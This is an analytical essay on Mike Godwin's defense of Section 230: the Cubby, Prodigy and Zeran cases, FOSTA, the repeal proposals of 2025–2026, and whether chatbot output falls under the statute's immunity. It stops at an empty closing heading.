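# Mike Godwin's defense of Section 230 and liability for AI-generated content

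## What Section 230 says and Godwin's part in its history

Section 230 is a 1996 United States statute that protects online services and their users from most lawsuits over material that someone else posted. A website generally cannot lose a libel suit over a comment it hosts, although the commenter can, whereas a newspaper can lose one over a letter it prints. Mike Godwin, an American lawyer who has worked on free speech online since 1990, is one of the law's longest-standing defenders. He is better known outside the law for Godwin's law, the adage that the longer an online argument runs, the likelier it is that someone brings up Hitler. Congress wrote Section 230 when people typed messages and companies stored and displayed them. A chatbot's output comes from the company's own software, and whether Godwin's reasons for the law extend to that company depends on the statute's wording and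 the problem Congress meant it to solve.

### Two libel suits

Under American libel law, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement, meaning a false one that damages somebody's reputation, is by default as liable as the person who first made it. This publisher liability covers everything a newspaper prints, including letters from outsiders. Booksellers, newsstands and libraries have distributor liability, which means they are liable for unlawful material only if they knew or had reason to know about it. A telephone company is a common carrier, which must carry all messages alike and is generally not liable for any of them.

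The milder rule for booksellers has a constitutional basis. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for having an obscene book in the shop, whether or not they knew its contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers under such a rule would stock only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to the rest.

The first important test online was *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe offered its subscribers more than 150 forums. It had hired an outside company to run the journalism forum, and that company had contracted with another firm for *Rumorville USA*, a daily newsletter about broadcasting. Robert Blanchard and his company, Cubby, Inc., sued CompuServe and the newsletter's publisher. They alleged that in April 1990 *Rumorville* had called their rival venture, Skuttlebut, a "new start-up scam" and claimed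 that the station WABC had "bounced" Blanchard.

The opinion, which Seltzer reprints in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, focuses largely on what CompuServe could have known. The newsletter's publisher loaded each issue straight into CompuServe's computers, where subscribers could read it at once, and CompuServe had no chance to review it first. Federal judge Peter Leisure called the service "in essence an electronic, for-profit library" and applied the distributor standard. CompuServe won without a trial because the plaintiffs had no specific evidence that it knew or had reason to know of the statements.

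Godwin welcomed the decision. In *Internet Libel*, a magazine column, Godwin (1993) used the bookstore comparison to explain it, but warned that it bound no other court and did not settle what happens once an operator knows about a libelous post. He wrote that the reasoning applied to services where users post freely, and that "this excludes Prodigy".

Prodigy had at least two million subscribers and marketed itself as a family service. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of "major criminal fraud" over a stock offering. The firm and its president sued Prodigy. On May 24, 1995, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. The evidence included articles in which Prodigy had compared itself to a newspaper. Prodigy also had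 content guidelines, a program that screened every posting for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete a message and send its author a prewritten explanation. Prodigy argued that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand, and that it had stopped manual review long before the posts in question. Ain still held that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to more liability than services that made no such choice.

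Neither company had written the words at issue. CompuServe avoided liability because it had little or no control over what the newsletter printed. Prodigy became responsible for a stranger's claims about a stock offering because it deleted other messages for insults and bad taste. A lawyer advising a new service in the summer of 1995 would have had to recommend checking everything or, far more cheaply, checking nothing. Ain anticipated this objection and answered that customers would pay extra for a controlled service, which would cover the added legal risk. He cited a law review article for this but no evidence of what families would pay. The price would have had to cover possible libels in tens of thousands of messages a day.

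Godwin later argued in *On Publishers, Carriers, and Bookstores* (Verfassungsblog, 2020) that Ain misread *Cubby* as forcing a choice between publisher and common carrier. This is a little unfair to the opinion, in which Ain recited the distributor rule and declared himself "in full agreement with Cubby". But the criticism is basically sound. Ain treated selecting content as the mark of a publisher, though booksellers also choose their stock and throw out what they dislike, and Leisure had noted that CompuServe could refuse to carry a publication altogether. Godwin's 1993 parenthesis fits poorly with his later criticism, unless he was thinking of the manual review that Prodigy said it had since abandoned.

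After the ruling, a trial still had to determine whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care (MediaLawLetter, 1995). According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop its $200 million suit in October 1995, before any trial, and Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had caused injury, though its lawyers insisted that this was not an apology.

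### How Congress answered

Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, used both services and liked that Prodigy had at least some moderation. His *The Origins and Original Intent of Section 230* (2020) says the ruling created a "perverse incentive" because only a service on which anything goes would be safe from unlimited liability. He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, wrote the *Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act* (1995) to remove that incentive. The bill's declared aim, according to EPIC's copy, was to encourage private initiatives that "improve user control over computer information services".

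The bill was also meant to counter a proposal by Senator James Exon of Nebraska, who wanted criminal penalties for anyone who put "indecent" material online where a person under 18 could see it. On June 14, 1995, the Senate added Exon's proposal, the Communications Decency Act, to a large telecommunications bill. EFF's *Constitutional Problems with the Communications Decency Amendment* (1995) gives the vote as 84 to 16. In August the House instead adopted the Cox–Wyden text by 420 to 4.

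Negotiators from the two chambers then had to combine their bills. According to Cox, the senators would accept Cox–Wyden but would not drop Exon, because 84 of their colleagues had already voted for it and none wanted to explain a reversal on pornography. The final bill included both. Congressional staff grouped them under one title, which is why Cox–Wyden bears the name of the Communications Decency Act, even though its sponsors wrote it as a rebuke to that act. President Clinton signed the full bill as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 that February.

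Cox has a stake in the law and was writing 25 years later, during a fight over amending it, and his memory slips in places. He dates the Senate debate to 1996 and says Prodigy settled for "a substantial figure", while the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press mentioned no payment. But records from the time support his main point. Ain said in his opinion that pending federal legislation might override it.

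### The text

The core of the statute is the 26-word subsection (c)(1): "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." The statute also defines two of the subsection's terms, as printed in the United States Code Service's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* (2019).

An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives multiple users access to a computer server. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), courts have applied the term to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist. It can also cover a library or an employer that provides computer access. The definition includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

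An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Most disputes over the law's reach are about what this phrase means. A company can be both a service for its users' posts and an information content provider for its own articles. The immunity covers only third-party content, meaning content from someone other than the service being sued. Because of the words "in part," a company can lose immunity for content it only helped to create or develop.

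Subsection (c)(2) deals with moderation. Part (A) protects a provider or user who, voluntarily and in good faith, restricts access to material that they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Part (B) protects those who supply tools for such filtering. Following an influential appeals court decision, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts read (c)(1) as barring suits over any of a publisher's usual decisions, including whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. A service can therefore often defend removals under (c)(1) as well, without showing good faith.

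The immunity has limits, which subsection (e) lists:

- Federal prosecutors can charge a service under any federal criminal statute.
- Copyright, trademark and other intellectual property claims proceed as if Section 230 did not exist.
- Federal law on the privacy of electronic communications, and similar state law, still applies.
- States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but not laws that are inconsistent with it.
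- Since 2018, trafficking victims can bring certain federal civil claims, and states can bring certain criminal charges, over sex trafficking and the promotion of prostitution.

Congress added the sex-trafficking exception through a law usually called FOSTA, whose effects are disputed. The exception does not affect the protection for good-faith removal in (c)(2)(A). The only earlier amendment, in 1998, required services to tell customers that parental-control tools exist.

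### One post, several possible defendants

Suppose Dana falsely writes on a town forum that a neighbor, Lee, poisoned a dog. Lee can sue Dana, who created the statement, but cannot win a libel suit against the company that runs the forum, because the statement is third-party content. This is true even if the company filters swearing and deletes insults, the kind of moderation that led Prodigy to lose its case. Godwin (2020) similarly writes in *Former Rep. Chris Cox Used His Testimony At Tuesday's Senate Hearing* that if he slanders someone in a restaurant, the proprietor should not be liable for the use of the premises.

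If Lee sends the company proof that the story is false and the company leaves the post up, it could face a suit under *Cubby* alone, because it now knows about the libel. Under Section 230, as courts have read it since *Zeran*, the company is still immune, because leaving a post up is a publisher's decision. Godwin says the statute aimed to restore "something like" the law after *Cubby*, but it gives a service that knows what it is carrying much more protection than *Cubby* did.

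Section 230 also protects any "user" of the service who merely passes on Dana's post, because the words are still Dana's. If the company takes the post down in good faith, Dana cannot recover damages for the removal. But if an employee adds a headline that calls Lee a dog poisoner, the company is directly liable for the headline because those are its own words. If Dana illustrated the post with a photograph whose copyright Lee owns, Section 230 is no defense to a copyright claim over the photograph.

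The arrangement works badly for Lee when Dana is anonymous. Seltzer notes that internet providers often have enough information to connect a posting to a real person, and a plaintiff can ask a court to order its release. If that fails, Lee has no one to sue for the injury.

### Godwin's posts and his interest in the law

Godwin came to the subject through bulletin boards. In early 1990, in his last semester of law school in Texas, he helped publicize a Secret Service raid on Steve Jackson Games, whose owner he knew from the Austin bulletin-board scene. According to the Internet Society's *Mike Godwin*, the episode led the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new civil liberties group, to hire him that November. He was its first staff lawyer. EFF spoke for people who ran or used small online forums, and these people had much to lose from publisher liability. In its June 1995 newsletter,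 EFF said the Prodigy ruling could have "major ramifications" for bulletin-board operators (EFF 1995).

When Exon's provisions became law, EFF joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others in a constitutional challenge, *Reno v. ACLU*. In *Looking Forward To Next 20 Years Of A Post-Reno Internet*, Godwin (2017) describes himself as one of the strategists and says he contributed particularly to the argument that online communities had value worth protecting. None of the ACLU's lead lawyers had been online when they decided to sue. On June 26, 1997, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down what the ACLU (2017) calls the anti-indecency portions of the law.

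Section 230 survived because nobody had challenged it. Godwin wrote in Verfassungsblog in 2020 that the challengers "were careful not to challenge Section 230" because they knew that most services and subscribers would be unhappy with a choice between newspaper-style editing and no curation at all. In a speech in April 1996, while the case was under way, he asked why anything legal in a Barnes & Noble bookstore should be illegal on the internet. He discussed indecency and copyright at length but did not mention Section 230, according to the transcript in *Internet Symposium* (1996). Godwin also overstated the scope of the decision when he wrote in 2020 that the Court struck down every other provision of the Communications Decency Act, since the Congressional Research Service lists only two provisions that were struck down.

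From July 2007 to October 2010 Godwin was general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia. Volunteers write the encyclopedia, much of it about living people. As the foundation's lawyer, Godwin had a direct interest in Section 230, because without it anyone unhappy with an entry could try to hold the foundation liable. He disclosed this work when praising Cox's testimony, writing, "We depended on Section 230 a lot." In 2024 Wikimedia received 664 requests to change or remove content, not counting copyright complaints, and granted four, according to EFF's *The Internet Still Works* (2026).

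Godwin then worked at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets and limited government, from 2015 to 2020. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Mike Godwin* lists his posts there as general counsel and director of innovation policy, and the R Street Institute's *Mike Godwin* now lists him as a former distinguished senior fellow. He had no client to defend against libel suits in that job, but arguing against new regulation fit the institute's general outlook. His fullest defenses of Section 230 date from 2017 to 2020. His most recent listed position, since October 2022, is policy and privacy lead at Anonym, an advertising technology company.

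## Godwin's case for immunity and against narrowing it

Godwin made the case for Section 230 in short articles, most of them replies to something that Congress, President Trump or a Supreme Court justice had just done. Four premises recur in them:

- An online service need not be either a publisher or a common carrier, because American law has long recognized a third position, that of the bookstore.
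- Nobody can read everything that users post before it appears.
- If Congress narrows the immunity, services will either remove far too much or avoid looking at what they host.
- The largest companies can afford new legal burdens, but their would-be competitors cannot.

Godwin uses the bookstore comparison and the volume of posts to argue for immunity, and his predictions about moderation and competition to argue against narrowing it.

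### The bookstore model

In May 2020 Twitter added fact-checking links to some of President Trump's tweets. Trump responded with an executive order on social media and a call to repeal Section 230. Godwin replied in *The Trump-Twitter War Shows That Section 230 Can Work Beautifully* (Slate, 2020). He wrote that critics such as Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley assume a service must earn its immunity by staying neutral, as a telephone company does. Others, including Godwin's friend the television writer David Simon, want the companies to act more like publishers and filter more.

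Godwin called the choice between publisher and common carrier a "false dichotomy". Bookstores, newsstands and libraries choose what to carry, but they don't have to read it all first or take legal responsibility for every page. In Verfassungsblog that October, he compared a social network run on the publisher model to military housing, where residents obey all the rules and have no presumptive right to speak. He compared one run as a common carrier to a sewer, into which anyone may drop anything.

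The bookstore model is based on *Smith v. California*, a 1959 case about a bookseller. *Smith* concerned obscenity, while many suits against online services allege libel. But Godwin points out that the Supreme Court relied on *Smith* five years later in a libel case, *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which protects people who make honest mistakes about public officials.

This is a convincing answer to the demand for neutrality, and even a critic of the law accepts part of it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who wants to revise Section 230, debated Godwin and Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the statute, in *Three Legal Scholars Debate the Internet Law That Everyone Seems to Hate Right Now* (Slate, 2020). She insisted that Section 230 does not require neutrality, and added that companies get their right to moderate from the First Amendment, not from the statute. So Twitter could have labeled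 Trump's tweets without Section 230, but it would have been less sure that labeling some tweets would not make it liable for the rest.

### Liability after a complaint

A bookseller who keeps selling a book after learning that it is libelous can lose a lawsuit. Section 230 protects an online service that keeps hosting a user's post after learning that it is libelous, so the bookstore model cannot justify all of the protection that Godwin defends.

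The additional protection comes from *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received abusive calls and death threats. He complained to AOL and later sued it for being slow to remove the posts. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred the suit even though AOL had known about the posts. It reasoned that holding services liable once they had been notified would defeat the statute's purposes of protecting them and encouraging them to police themselves.

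In October 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas urged the Supreme Court to reconsider that reading in a suitable case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading* reprints much of his statement, which includes three arguments from the text:

- The same 1996 act made it a crime to knowingly display obscene material to children, even if someone else created it. Congress was therefore unlikely to be abolishing liability for knowing distribution.
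- The Prodigy ruling had used the words "publisher" and "distributor" a year earlier, and Congress wrote only "publisher".
- In the subsection on removing content, Congress wrote that no provider "shall be held liable". It could have used the same sweeping phrase for hosting.

Slate published Godwin's reply, *Clarence Thomas Is Begging Someone to Sue Over Conservatives' Most-Hated Internet Law*, three days later. Slate's *Are You Sure Section 230 Is What's Bothering You?* (2020) quotes the reply's conclusion that communities where anyone can speak but everyone must obey some basic rules require "something very much like Section 230". That is a good reason to protect moderation, but Thomas's reading would protect it too. A service could still delete some posts and miss others, and would lose immunity only for unlawful posts that it knew about, or perhaps should have known about.

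Thomas's argument is weaker where he describes distributors as mere conduits without editorial control. The law professor Eric Goldman replied in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement* that a bookstore has to decide which books to stock and how to display them, and Godwin makes the same point. Techdirt's *Clarence Thomas Doesn't Like Section 230, Adding To His Anti-Free Speech Legacy* (2020) adds that Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, think the *Zeran* court read it correctly. Their later opinion is only weak evidence of what Congress as a whole enacted. Eugene Volokh, who favors broad immunity as policy and thinks the text can support it, nonetheless called Thomas's analysis "forceful and thoughtful".

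The best defense of *Zeran* is a practical one, which Kosseff made in the Slate debate. Suppose a restaurant tells Yelp, the review site, that a customer's bad review is false and defamatory, and demands its removal. Without Section 230, Yelp must either delete the review or defend a libel case over whether it was false, including discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Yelp does not know whether the review is true and has little at stake in any single review, so it will probably delete it either way. Any business could then get critical reviews removed by sending a letter.

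Godwin made a similar argument about accusations against powerful people. He said that Section 230 gives movements such as #MeToo "breathing space", and that he wanted activists like Rose McGowan to be heard without companies feeling they must remove "possibly defamatory content". This answers the objection about knowledge but gives up the strict bookstore comparison. Godwin described the law more exactly in an American Enterprise Institute symposium (*Should Big Tech be held more liable for the content*). He said services got "something like common-carriage legal protections" together with the freedom to shape their own spaces, and were not liable for material they had wrongly judged to be lawful. They have roughly the protection of a telephone company and the discretion of a bookseller, while neither of those businesses has both.

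*Zeran* also protects services in cases unlike the Yelp example. Thomas cited a Texas ruling that gave a company immunity from civil claims for knowingly hosting child pornography. Such images are plainly illegal, so a company doesn't have to investigate them as it would a disputed restaurant review. In his symposium answer, Godwin also counts copyright law's notice-and-takedown system as part of the same American economic success. That system protects services on the condition that they remove material after a complaint, so liability after notice is evidently compatible with large and profitable platforms. This doesn't establish whether the system leaves lawful posts alone.

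Kosseff favored a compromise in a proposed bill, the PACT Act. A victim could have a post removed once a court had found it defamatory, so a judge would decide whether the post was true. Kosseff's one worry was forged court orders.

### The volume of posts

Godwin said in the debate that one editor could read the whole *New York Times* every day, but a million editors could not keep up with Facebook. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says popular platforms review millions of posts per day, usually after publication and often with the help of imperfect software. Small sites have this problem too. Techdirt, a technology blog, said its spam filter had stopped more than a million comments in six months.

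The spam filter is also evidence against the premise taken literally, since software can scan everything before it appears. But spam is usually recognizable from the message itself. If Dana writes that Lee poisoned a dog, the forum can't tell from the post whether it happened. The premise holds up well as a claim about judging posts rather than reading them.

The volume of posts matters much less once someone complains about a particular one. People could easily read the few hundred requests that the Wikimedia Foundation received in 2024. Godwin could fairly reply that refusing a request currently carries little legal risk, and that the number of requests would rise if every letter threatened a lawsuit. That would be a reason to discourage abusive complaints, but not obviously a reason to ignore all complaints.

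Some lawsuits do not depend on whether a company reads users' posts. Thomas listed claims over a dating app that allegedly lacked basic safety features against harassment and impersonation, and over a Snapchat feature that allegedly encouraged reckless driving. He argued that these plaintiffs were suing over the companies' own misconduct in designing their products. Volokh disagreed, arguing that publishers also decide how to arrange their material and which features to include. The courts have partly moved toward Thomas's view, and in 2021 an appeals court revived the Snapchat case. Godwin's point about a million editors is weak here, because a company can review a few product features before releasing them.

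### The moderator's dilemma and the sex-trafficking law

Godwin warned most specifically about narrowing the immunity when Congress was considering a bill against online sex trafficking. Trafficking victims had sued Backpage.com, a classified-advertising site, alleging that it had written its posting rules to make trafficking easier, accepted anonymous payments, and stripped photographs of data that could have helped trace crimes. In 2016 an appeals court held that Section 230 barred the suit.

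Senator Rob Portman of Ohio introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA) in August 2017, mainly to make it easier for victims and state attorneys general to sue Backpage. Godwin opposed it in Slate that month and wrote about it again in March 2018, in an article also available from the R Street Institute as *Why Internet advocates are against the anti–sex trafficking bill*. By then the House had passed a combined bill by 388 to 25. It had added SESTA's broader grounds for suing to its own bill, FOSTA, which had originally covered only people who intended to facilitate trafficking.

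Godwin wrote that a start-up facing these risks could practice "supercensorship", removing anything that seemed even remotely dangerous, or abandon the project. Or it could stop monitoring its users, so that nobody could accuse it of "knowing" facilitation. This is the moderator's dilemma, in which a company has a better defense if it never looks for traffickers, because searching gives it knowledge that plaintiffs can use against it.

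Godwin predicted that the bill would make the internet less open and less safe, including for the people it was supposed to protect. He quoted Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warned that a single lawsuit could put a small platform out of business. He also argued that the bill was unnecessary for its main target, Backpage, because prosecutors could probably pursue the site already.

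He was right about Backpage. Federal authorities seized the site in April 2018, days before President Trump signed the combined bill. The seizure did not help the victims who had lost in 2016, and they had reason to want the law changed regardless of what prosecutors could do.

The prediction that services would withdraw also came true in at least one prominent case. Craigslist said it could not take the risk and closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote, so lawful users lost the service because others might misuse it.

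There is less evidence of the predicted wave of litigation, at least under the new federal crime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used the provision in only one case and that one person had sought damages under it, without success. The office also found that platforms had moved abroad after the Backpage seizure and that investigators had more trouble gathering tips and evidence. This fits Godwin's warning about safety, though the seizure and the new law came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

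Courts then read the law narrowly. In a 2022 case against Reddit, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that victims can use the new exception only if the website's own conduct broke the criminal trafficking law. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read the ban on promoting prostitution as roughly a ban on aiding and abetting it. These rulings removed some of the uncertainty Godwin had feared, which may be one reason his broader forecast, that Congress would "arguably cripple" the internet, did not come true. Large and small sites still host users' posts. On balance, FOSTA's effects support a modest version of the moderator's dilemma, in which the services at greatest legal risk shut down or leave and most others continue.

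### Competition and the cost of defending suits

Godwin thought Google and Facebook would survive an outright repeal of Section 230 because they could pay for more monitoring and lawyers, while new companies could not. He saw Mark Zuckerberg's stated openness to reform as a sign of this, since Facebook could afford to meet almost any standard Congress set, and it was no problem for Zuckerberg if a start-up could not. Godwin also expected uniform legal duties to make services more alike. Section 230 lets one service be like the Disney Channel and another cater to adults, so companies can compete over their rules as well as their size.

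Today's giants grew up under Section 230, which is an obvious difficulty for Godwin's argument about competition. He acknowledged in the symposium that Facebook and Google were dominant, "at least for now", so the immunity clearly does not guarantee competition. He may still be right that narrowing it would make matters worse. But Congress could exempt small services from new duties, which would greatly weaken this argument, though services without the exemption would still face the moderator's dilemma.

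Franks doubted that even full repeal would be a catastrophe. She said in the debate that companies would still have the First Amendment and other defenses, and that although there would be "a flood of frivolous litigation", most of the cases would fail. Godwin agreed that services "wouldn't become strictly liable", meaning liable regardless of fault. "But they'd have to defend," he said. "Only big companies can afford to defend a lot." Kosseff also said that many plaintiffs who lose under Section 230 would lose without it, and that much of its value is that it spares services the expense of defeating those claims on other grounds.

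A recent ruling has reduced that value. Meta and TikTok face thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction, and both tried to appeal immediately after a trial judge declined to dismiss some of the claims. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected the appeals as premature. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, holds that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit". Trial judges can still dismiss a case early under Section 230, but if a judge wrongly refuses, the company may have to go through the whole case before a higher court can correct the mistake.

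Mike Masnick (2026), in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argued that early dismissal is the main benefit of the law. He recalled a 2008 opinion in which the Ninth Circuit warned that websites could "face death by ten thousand duck-bites". Masnick also reported Kosseff's objection that the court got the legislative history wrong. Late in the drafting, Congress added "No cause of action may be brought", which seems an odd choice for a mere defense to liability. Meta can pay for several years of litigation, but a small forum before a similar judge may have to settle or delete whatever prompted the suit. The ruling therefore makes Godwin's argument about cost more pressing than it was in 2020.

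### Franks's reforms and Godwin's concessions

Franks proposed limiting Section 230's protection to speech, because much of what people do online is not speech, and denying immunity to services that show "deliberate indifference to unlawful conduct". Her main example was nonconsensual pornography, the distribution of someone's intimate images without permission. She said a federal criminal ban would help, because Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions, but victims would still be unable to bring civil claims against the platforms. Congress passed such a ban, the Take It Down Act, in 2025, but her point about civil claims still stands.

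Godwin's point about legal costs applies especially to a deliberate indifference standard. Under Section 230 as it stands, a judge can often dismiss a case because the complaint itself shows that a user wrote the offending post. Whether a company was deliberately indifferent depends on what its employees knew and decided to do, and finding that out may require internal emails and sworn testimony. Careful services would sometimes have to pay for this process too. But Godwin does not show that their expense matters more than the injury to a victim who cannot identify the person who posted the images. Franks's standard is also much narrower than repeal, since an honest mistake about a disputed restaurant review is not deliberate indifference.

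Godwin wrote in the symposium that there was "nothing wrong with revisiting Section 230" and that its protections might need refining. In 2018 he reported that many specialists thought the original FOSTA, with its strict requirement of intent, would have done less damage. He also blamed the companies for some of the confusion, because they had talked as if they were neutral platforms when they had always reserved the right to remove content. But he suggested only one very mild amendment in the debate, which was for Congress to say more clearly in the statute's introductory findings that it expects services to make choices about content. That would help counter demands for neutrality but would do nothing for someone in Zeran's position.

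### Repeal efforts in late 2026

At the end of 2020, Kosseff predicted that Congress would probably repeal Section 230 outright because its critics could not agree on how to reform it. Godwin was less pessimistic. He thought members of Congress would back down once they heard that they might shut down Wikipedia and have to explain that to their children and grandchildren. He has been right so far that Congress would not repeal Section 230.

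The main repeal bill is the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, introduced on December 17, 2025, with eight other senators. The ten sponsors are evenly split between the parties. The bill would end Section 230 two years after enactment so that people harmed online could take companies to court, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Durbin's office. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk's *Sunset Section 230 Act* still listed it as introduced in late August 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In the House, Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office has announced a similar measure, the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act, which she presents as a way to force Congress to rewrite the law.

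A narrower proposal, from Hawley and Durbin, has advanced further. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Recklessness is easier to prove than the intent required by the original FOSTA, and it is not far from Franks's deliberate indifference. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on November 17 that the proposal was part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill. Durbin, who is retiring in January, urged Congress to pass the bill before the session ends.

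## Whether a chatbot's words count as its maker's own

When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on Section 230 in July 2020, Christopher Cox gave it a short test for deciding who is responsible for something online. Godwin reported the test on Techdirt the next day. It has three questions:

- Did the person create the content? If so, that person is liable for anything illegal in it.
- Did someone else create it? Then that someone else is liable.
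- Did the person do anything to develop content that another created, even in part? If so, both are liable.

Godwin presented this as an answer to the myth that Section 230 protects websites that knowingly take part in illegal activity. He thought some witnesses were wrong on fine points, though he didn't say which, but he had only praise for Cox.

OpenAI released ChatGPT more than two years later, and Godwin does not seem to have applied the test to chatbots in print. How his principles apply to them therefore has to be inferred. Godwin (2024), in *AI Is Like the Dawn of Modern Medicine*, compares AI with medicine in the early nineteenth century, when patients could rarely tell good doctors from quacks. He complains about "hallucination", output that looks reliable but isn't, and wants a code of ethics before society decides "whether—and how—to regulate". He does not mention Section 230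 or discuss who should be liable for a chatbot's libelous output.

### Material contribution

Cox's third question is very strict if read literally. A forum employee who corrects the spelling in Dana's post about Lee has done something to develop it. Cox seems to have accepted that result, because he told the senators that a platform that actually reviews and edits material loses its immunity for it. Courts are more lenient. They protect ordinary editing and ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

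The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who needed them. New users had to use menus to state their sex, their sexual orientation, and whether they would bring children. The site then used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Fair-housing groups sued, alleging discrimination. The court denied immunity for the menus and the filtered searches because the site had required users to provide the allegedly illegal information. Some users had stated their prejudices much more openly in a blank box marked "Additional Comments", but the court granted immunity for that box because the site had not asked for or encouraged such remarks.

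In the opinion's libel example, a website keeps its immunity if it trims a user's message for length, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message reading "[Name] did not steal the artwork." The website loses immunity in the second case because its deletion created the libel.

A company that loses immunity can still win the lawsuit. In 2012 the same court held that the housing laws did not cover a person's choice of roommate, and Roommates.com won.

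### One false sentence in five settings

Suppose that the sentence "Lee poisoned a dog" is false, and that Lee sues the company whose service displayed it.

| Where the sentence appears | Cox's questions | Material contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's post on a forum | Dana created it, so the forum is immune | Immune |
| A search engine's excerpt from Dana's post | Dana created it, so the search company is immune | Immune |
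| A chatbot's faithful summary of a false article | Unclear: a journalist made the claim, but the company's software wrote the summary | Probably immune, because the falsehood came from the article |
| A chatbot's repetition of what Dana typed | Dana created it, so the company is immune if it added nothing | Immune |
| A chatbot's invention | The company created it, or at least helped to, so it is not immune | Not immune |

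Search excerpts can mislead even when every word comes from the source. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because its excerpt from a list of Texas court cases ran his name together with an unrelated case about indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in 2016 that Section 230 protected Google.

The two tests can lead to different results for the faithful summary. A chatbot rarely copies an article word for word, so on a literal reading of Cox's third question the company has helped to develop the content. Under *Roommates.com*, the rewording does not remove the company's immunity if the article already accused Lee. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) takes this more lenient view, arguing that a company is immune when its AI "simply aggregates existing information", even if the result is defamatory, but not when the AI fabricates something harmful. EFF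 admits that the gray area is large when the output blends the user's input with the AI's.

A chatbot repeating a user's accusation is an easy case only if it adds nothing. If Dana alone sees the answer, Lee probably has no libel claim anyway, because libel requires the statement to reach someone other than the person it is about, and the only such person, Dana, already believed it. But if Dana asks for a notice to hang up around the neighborhood and the chatbot adds that Lee bought the poison on Tuesday, the software has supplied the detail that makes Dana's accusation convincing. The company would then have difficulty claiming it contributed nothing material.

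### The case for immunity

Jess Miers, a lawyer, made an early and detailed case for immunity in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, published by Techdirt in March 2023. At the time, she worked for the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition.

Miers started with search engines, where courts had protected Google's excerpts and the search suggestions that software generates while a user types. She argued that ChatGPT likewise does nothing until someone prompts it, and that it builds its answers entirely from text that other people put on the web. She compared it to the blank comments box on Roommates.com because it does not push anyone toward unlawful requests. She accepted that OpenAI would probably lose immunity if it hard-coded unlawful answers.

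The comparison with the comments box is weak because Roommates.com displayed what its users had typed there, while someone who asks a chatbot "Who is Lee?" has typed nothing false. The claim that the answer consists of other people's information also has a problem. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, whose author's firm represents a plaintiff suing Google over chatbot output, argues that this defense should fail if the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The article also cites Eugene Volokh's observation that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have encountered, and that this doesn't excuse them from liability for libel.

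Miers acknowledged some of this in a reply to a reader under the article, where she wrote that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that it was better to treat the user who writes the prompt as the creator. That approach works if Dana asks for a false story about Lee, but not if a stranger asks an innocent question.

By January 2026, Miers was a law professor at the University of Akron and had changed her view of the statute. She said in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that chatbots generate speech expressing "the developers' own editorial framing", so their providers are at least partial creators and fall outside Section 230. She now favors a new immunity designed for generative AI, and says it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

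Miers's practical argument from 2023 does not depend on how one reads the statute. Many independent developers offer chatbots and could not afford a stream of lawsuits. A malicious user could also prompt a chatbot until it produced something unlawful and then sue, which would turn it into what Miers called a "perpetual litigation machine". Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who disagreed with her on the legal question, had a similar worry. He warned that companies would restrict what their models could be used for and censor lawful speech to be safe, and that start-ups would suffer more than Google or Microsoft.

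### The case against immunity

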